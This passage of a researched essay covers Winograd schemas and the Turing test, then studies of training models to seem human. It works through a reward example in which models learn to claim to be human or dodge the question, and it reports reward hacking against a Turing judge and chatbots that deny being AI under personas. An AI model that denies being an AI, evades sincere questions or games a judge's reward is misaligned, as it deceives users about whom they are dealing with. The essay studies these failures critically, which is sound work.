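The answer to the first question is the trophy, and the answer to the second is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either object in both sentences. A person relies on knowing that an object has to be smaller than its container. A joke or a change of subject scores nothing, and no judge has to decide whether the answer sounded human.

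Organisers held the first contest in New York in 2016 and offered $25,000 to a program that could answer 90% of the questions correctly. People had scored 92% on a set of 160 examples. The best program scored 58%, and guessing would have scored 45% on average, because some questions had more than two possible answers. The scores clearly separated people from programs, and no program had to say anything about itself.

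Language models changed this within about three years. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le replaced the pronoun with each possible answer and had language models calculate which version was more probable. In the example, a model would compare "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big". This method correctly answered about 64% of a standard set of 273 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues then collected about 44,000 similar problems for *WinoGrande* (2020). After further training on these, a language model called RoBERTa answered 90% of the standard set correctly, enough to have won the prize. Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who had proposed the challenge, later co-wrote an article called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

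Few people concluded that RoBERTa understood suitcases as a person does. One reason is that some schemas can be solved without understanding them. In "The race car zoomed past the school bus because it was going so fast", a program can choose the race car because "race car" and "fast" often occur together. Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered their problems to remove such clues, and on the filtered set RoBERTa scored 79% while people scored 94%. Later models narrowed that gap too. But the original questions had been on the internet for years, so a high score from a model trained on internet text may partly reflect memory.

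New questions can reduce these problems, but they don't settle what a correct answer shows. One person may argue that a model which gets thousands of unfamiliar examples right must represent something about size and containers, and that understanding them is nothing more than this. Another may accept the same score but reply that the model has learned how people write about containers and has never packed anything. Block's objection to Turing's game also applies here, because he thought intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers, and a multiple-choice test records only the answers.

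The test involves no deception, but that doesn't make it valid. In one respect it is weaker than the imitation game it was meant to replace, because everybody knows the form of the question in advance and researchers can train a model on tens of thousands of examples. In the imitation game, an interrogator who received the right answer about the trophy could then ask whether it would fit if somebody took it apart, or what else to do with it if the airline charged for a second bag.

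## Training that rewards seeming human

Winograd schemas became a weaker test of understanding once researchers could train models on thousands of similar questions. The imitation game has a worse problem, because developers can train a model on the interrogators' verdicts. An ordinary Turing test doesn't change the machine, but training on the verdicts makes the model more likely to repeat whatever deceived earlier interrogators. It may then do the same in conversations with people who never agreed to take part in the game.

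### The verdict as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a number that measures how well the model did. For the imitation game, the obvious choice is:

R = 1 if the judge picks the model as the human, and R = 0 otherwise

The average of R over many games is the win rate. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of their three-party study, calls the test "an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people". A developer who trains a model to increase R is therefore training that ability.

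In an invented example, a judge asks "Who am I talking to?" and the model can give only two replies, "I'm 19, from Ohio" or "I'm an AI". At first it gives the Ohio reply in 10% of games. Judges pick it as the human in 60% of the games where it gives the Ohio reply and in 10% of the games where it says it is an AI, perhaps because a few judges think it is joking. After every 1,000 games, the developer adjusts the model to give each reply as often as that reply appeared in the games it won.

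| Round | Games with "I'm 19, from Ohio" | Won | Games with "I'm an AI" | Won | Ohio's share of the wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 900 | 90 | 40% |
| 2 | 400 | 240 | 600 | 60 | 80% |
| 3 | 800 | 480 | 200 | 20 | 96% |

At first, the model gives the true answer 90% of the time. After three rounds of training, it gives the false answer 96% of the time, though nobody instructed it to claim to be human and the training added no information about Ohio. Most real training methods change a model in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

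The developer could try to prevent this with a penalty:

R′ = R − λD

D is 1 if the model denies being a machine to someone who sincerely asks, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the size of the penalty. If the judge's question is sincere, the Ohio reply now earns an average reward of 0.6 − λ, while the honest reply still earns 0.1. Training therefore favors the honest reply when λ is greater than 0.5, the amount the false answer adds to the win rate. If the developer's check catches only half the denials, λ has to be greater than 1.

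The model may have a third option, which is to dodge the question with a reply such as "lol what kind of question is that". This avoids the penalty because it denies nothing. Suppose it wins 40% of the time. With λ at 0.7, the Ohio reply earns −0.1, the honest reply 0.1 and the dodge 0.4, so the training teaches evasion, which was Eugene Goostman's method. To make honesty the best policy, the developer would have to penalise dodging by more than 0.3. The developer also needs a way to tell sincere questions from those asked in an agreed game, which may be worded identically.

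The example is unfair to the imitation game in one way, because the model in it cannot win by being good at anything. If judges asked about sonnets and followed up on the answers, training on R would also favour the ability to discuss sonnets. But training favours whatever wins, and the judges in Jones and Bergen's games focused more on style than on knowledge. A model trained on such games would pass more often whether or not it was intelligent. P(pass | not intelligent) would therefore rise, making a pass weaker evidence of intelligence.

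### Learning from human text

A model can present itself as human without being rewarded for seeming human. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports that when researchers repeatedly asked a language model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river, birdsong in the morning or a jog through a park. When they asked for the diary of a fictional AI, 12 of 25 entries had content about being an AI.

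The simplest explanation for the jog is that people wrote the diaries in the training text, and the model produced a typical one. *Who Put the I in AI?* points out that anyone who accepts this explanation should also apply it to the sentence "As an AI language model, I do not…", because that is how assistants talk in transcripts. If so, neither the jog nor the disclaimer is good evidence of what the model takes itself to be. This is fairly encouraging for developers, since it suggests that a model can learn to say it is a machine in much the same way as it learns to describe a morning run.

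The same behavior appears in products. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) collects examples from the press and social media, including one in which Meta's AI assistant described an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit" that it said it had never ended up using. The assistant didn't claim to be human, but it wrote like a person giving away a possession, and anyone who believed it would have to conclude that it was human.

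### Raters who like warmth

Preference training could add to this if the people who compare answers favour warmth or personality. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) describes training that directly rewards a soothing tone. The researchers made more soothing versions of doctors' replies to patients, then used each pair for preference training, with the soothing version preferred and the original rejected.

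This model learned to sound less like the people in its data and more like a comforting ideal. Training for warmth doesn't necessarily produce humanlikeness, or vice versa. The design also doesn't reward claiming to be human, although a soothing phrase such as "I know how hard that is" comes close to such a claim.

It is also doubtful that people usually prefer a humanlike tone. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures how humanlike a text sounds by using GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate whether the text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". "Hello!" scores as humanlike, and computer code doesn't. In more than 400,000 examples from datasets in which people had chosen between answers, the preferred answers were less humanlike on average. Participants in the paper's user study felt that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer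 and less informative. They also sometimes found phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" misleading, because a language model can't do what the phrase describes.

Yet Cheng and colleagues also found that chatbots' answers have a more humanlike tone than web pages, though a less humanlike one than people's answers to the same questions. They attribute the difference from web pages to the conversational setting in which chatbots answer. They also say this difference suggests that the tone comes from later stages of training, such as preference training, and not from the web text on which models first train. The comparison can't show how much the setting and the training each contribute. Collins writes that chatbots seem to have been developed with the Turing test in mind, but this is hard to reconcile with the tidy, courteous manner that reveals GPT-4o as a machine to most interrogators.

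### Training a model to pass for a particular person

Some researchers have used the game's score as a reward quite openly, and for a respectable purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, wanted a model that could stand in for the human users of a chatbot, so that developers could test assistants without recruiting people. They began with Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, and trained it to imitate real users' messages. They then had a much larger model act as judge. It saw a user's earlier messages and two replies, one by that user and one by the model, and scored from 1 to 7 how likely the model's reply was to be the real one. A score of 4 meant that it couldn't decide. The reward was:

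r = (min(score, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 4 therefore earns 0.5, while 5, 6 and 7 all earn about 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward at a score of 5 because in early experiments the model learned to seem more human to the judge than the real humans did. They took this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. By that reasoning, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate with a persona prompt would be a warning sign.

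Wang and colleagues then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from each pair. The table gives the share of choices in which they picked the model's reply.

| Training | Messages to chatbots | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating real users' messages | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarded for seeming to be the user | 57% | 50% |

With chatbot messages, imitation alone was enough for the model to pass as human at chance level. The Turing reward raised it significantly above chance, but a reward for making the same points as the real user did not. With Reddit comments, the two rewards did about equally well. The effect on human judges was therefore modest, and the judges could only read a single reply and could not ask questions.

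The comparison with larger models is more useful to critics of the imitation game. A separate AI judge rated the small model's replies as more human than GPT-5's after the small model was trained on the Turing reward. GPT-5 scored only slightly better than the small model had before any of this training. It often wrote long, cautious replies that sounded like an assistant's. If the score had measured intelligence, GPT-5 should have scored much higher than the small model.

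Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person is well suited to impersonating them and could be used for fraud. They recommend safeguards such as watermarks, hidden marks that identify a text as machine-made. Their reward neither singles out nor discourages denials of being a machine, so it favours the reply "yes, I'm a person" if a real user would have said that.

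### When imitation teaches something else

Training for indistinguishability can also make a model more competent, which is the best evidence against a blanket version of the objection. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes experiments that trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to pass for a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rather than for a human. When the small model answered a question, the stronger model estimated the probability that it had written the answer itself, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. The small model was never shown correct answers or the stronger model's answers, and the stronger model was never asked whether an answer was right.

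The researchers trained the small model separately on four kinds of question, then tested it on new questions of the same kind. For comparison, the last column shows the results of rewarding it for correct answers.

| Task | Accuracy before training | After rewards for passing as the stronger model | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 57.9% | 70.3% | 69.0% |
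| School mathematics | 55.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Writing short programs | 38.8% | 44.3% | 47.0% |
| Writing database queries | 47.9% | 59.8% | 59.0% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve training runs, three for each task, probably because the stronger model is usually right, so a wrong answer doesn't look like its own work. To check this, the researchers made 100 correct answers from each task wrong with the smallest possible edit, such as changing the final number. The stronger model was more likely to claim the correct version as its own in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons. Adding a harmless line at the start of an answer had much less effect. But in two of the tasks, the edit left a wrong conclusion at the end of sound working, and the stronger model may have been reacting to the contradiction.

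This lends some support to Dennett's view that imitating a competent speaker well enough requires competence. But the result depends on whom the model imitates and what the judge notices. DeepSeek's answers were better than the small model's, and the questions had right answers. A model would learn much less from imitating a person chatting about the weekend, and a model trained to pass for human at long sums would learn to get some of them wrong, as Turing's witness did.

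Even when a model is trained to imitate a stronger one, its reward can rise while its measured skill falls. The researchers repeated the experiment once for each task with GPT-5 Mini as the judge, and accuracy rose in three of the four. In school mathematics it fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, even though GPT-5 Mini judged slightly more of the answers to be its own. GPT-5 Mini had accepted 85% of them from the start, which left little to learn. The small model had also started writing its answers in a format that the marking program rejected, so the fall may reflect formatting more than mathematical ability.

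### Humanlike behaviour over several turns

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) tested four ordinary chatbots from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 14 kinds of humanlike behaviour. These included saying "I", expressing sympathy, and claiming to have feelings or a body. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each chatbot. Each conversation opened with a remark meant to invite humanlike behaviour, such as a question about the chatbot's childhood.

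All four chatbots behaved similarly. They mostly built a relationship with the user, for instance by showing empathy, and often used the first person. Only two of the 14 behaviours, validating the user's feelings and saying "I", appeared in more than half of each chatbot's messages. Conversations about friendship and life coaching produced the most humanlike behaviour. For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances in a conversation came in the second turn or later, so a test that stops after one answer would miss them.

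Little of this amounts to claiming to be human. But in one of their examples, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot deals with such situations. It replies that deep breaths have helped it and that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes. Like the air conditioner example, this reply falsely implies a human life. It was meant to sound sympathetic, and there was no interrogator to fool.

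Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people talk to either a very humanlike or a much less humanlike version of a chatbot, and the behaviours they had counted predicted how human it seemed. In one check, people rated how humanlike each side was in some of the conversations where a model played the user. The model playing the user averaged 4.46 out of 5, and the chatbots averaged 3.47. That model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also one of the four chatbots, so how human a model seems depends largely on the role it is given.

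### Asking a model whether it is an AI

A model that sounds human may still admit to being an AI when asked. Three studies have tested this by giving models different instructions and counting how often they admitted it.

In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models in 20 different ways whether they were AIs. Most admitted it almost every time when their instructions only told them to be helpful assistants. Adding one sentence that told the model it was a 20-year-old woman called Jane could lower the rate below 50% in most of them. When the instructions also told the model not to say it was an AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

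Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 models a profession and asked less direct questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. Some of those playing a neurosurgeon described medical school and years of surgical training. Two of the lead researchers on *Disclosure By Design* later built a larger benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), from questions that 784 people in 49 countries wrote or spoke for it. The table gives the share of answers in which models said they were AI. The *RealityTest* row covers only the models that did best in its main comparison.

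| Study | With no human role | With a role | Told to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Almost 100% in most models | Below 50% in most models | Below 1.5% |
| Diep | 99.8–99.9% | 36.2% | – |
| *RealityTest*, best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

In the main comparison, every model was given a role, such as customer service agent or AI companion, and the rate at which the 17 text models admitted being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. OpenAI's GPT-4o admitted it 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, which suggests that training decisions matter a great deal. But the wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. The models also admitted being an AI less often in scenarios built around scams and fake dating profiles, where the truth matters most.

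*RealityTest* and Gausen and colleagues count only a clear admission, so a model that jokes or changes the subject scores the same as one that claims to be human. An 8% admission rate therefore doesn't mean the model lied 92% of the time. Diep didn't ask whether the model was an AI, so a model playing a neurosurgeon who talks about medical school has answered the question it was asked. It is also unclear whether the models had reason to think the questions were sincere. If somebody asks a model to play a character called Jane and then asks Jane whether she is human, "yes" may be the answer that person wants.

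As far as the tests reveal, no one had trained these models to win an imitation game. The models usually admit readily to being AI, but the tests show that a single sentence of instruction can override this habit. A developer who rewarded a model for seeming human would put further pressure on it.

### A humanlike manner without the false claim

A chatbot can sound like a person without claiming to be one. Asked for the capital of Malawi, a chatbot can say "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe", which is chatty but doesn't suggest that it has a human life. Another chatbot, asked how it was doing, replied that it was spending time with its four sisters. Cheng and colleagues give both as examples of extremely humanlike tone, though only the second would deceive anyone into thinking the chatbot was a person.

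Their measure treats such features together, so it doesn't show how to remove the mentions of sisters while keeping the cheerful tone. But developers can use it to control how humanlike a model sounds overall. Cheng and colleagues used it to choose pairs of answers for preference training, in which the less humanlike answer was preferred. The trained model sounded less human and performed as well as before. People who compared the answers liked the less humanlike ones because they gave more information for their length and a more accurate picture of what a language model can do.

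Diep's results suggest that a model can keep a human role and still be honest about itself. In a second experiment, he added one sentence to the instructions for the neurosurgeon role, telling the model to answer honestly if anyone asked what it really was. Admissions rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, and the role stayed in place. Telling the model always to prioritise honesty raised them only to 26.2%, perhaps because it answered as an honest neurosurgeon would, by describing the character's medical training. The improvement came from a change in the instructions, however, and whoever writes them can leave the sentence out.

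That is why Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to admit that they are AI. They suggest preference training in which raters also score honesty about identity, and training with instructions that tell the model to hide what it is. The model would learn to adjust its style when instructed but still admit that it is an AI. They tested only a simpler remedy, beginning the instructions with a requirement to disclose. When later instructions told the model to conceal that it was an AI, it disclosed this less than 25% of the time. They also warn that a model rewarded for such honesty may start saying "As an AI…" where nobody wants it, which would spoil the role-play they hope to protect.

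### Agreed play and sincere questions

Gausen and colleagues distinguish a model's role from its identity. A model playing a part may answer "yes" to "Are you a maths tutor?" or even "Are you my girlfriend?", because these questions are about a function it can perform. "Are you a human?" is a question of fact, which the model should always answer truthfully, even in the middle of a story. A model that followed this rule would lose the imitation game whenever an interrogator asked if it was human.

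Anthropic sets a different rule in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely, but role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying. This is close to Fallis's view that some settings suspend the rule against saying what one believes to be false. Anthropic's rule seems to let a model play Turing's game with a willing interrogator. But the model has to judge whether a question is sincere, and the person asking may not be sure herself. A lonely user who set up a romantic role-play last week may sincerely want to know today whether she is talking to an AI.

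Gausen and colleagues' rule avoids that judgement, but it spoils some harmless games. That seems a minor drawback for a commercial chatbot. A researcher who wants to run a Turing test can find a model without the rule, whereas someone who has begun to wonder whether an online friend is human has few other ways to find out.

The law mostly requires companies to disclose that a system is an AI, whether or not anyone asks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would already be obvious to a reasonably observant person. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower, though researchers often cite it as a similar requirement. As passed, it forbids using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to deceive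 them into a purchase or influence their vote, so it doesn't cover a bot that poses as a human only to keep someone company.

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. If a reasonable user could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it isn't one. If the operator knows the user is a minor, it must also repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation.

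A notice of this kind doesn't stop a company from training its model to seem human, and a small label is easy to miss or forget. But a rule that depends on a direct question also has a gap, because people often don't ask one. *RealityTest* put people in situations where they couldn't be sure whether they were talking to an AI, and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies asked outright. People did so less often in the dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match.
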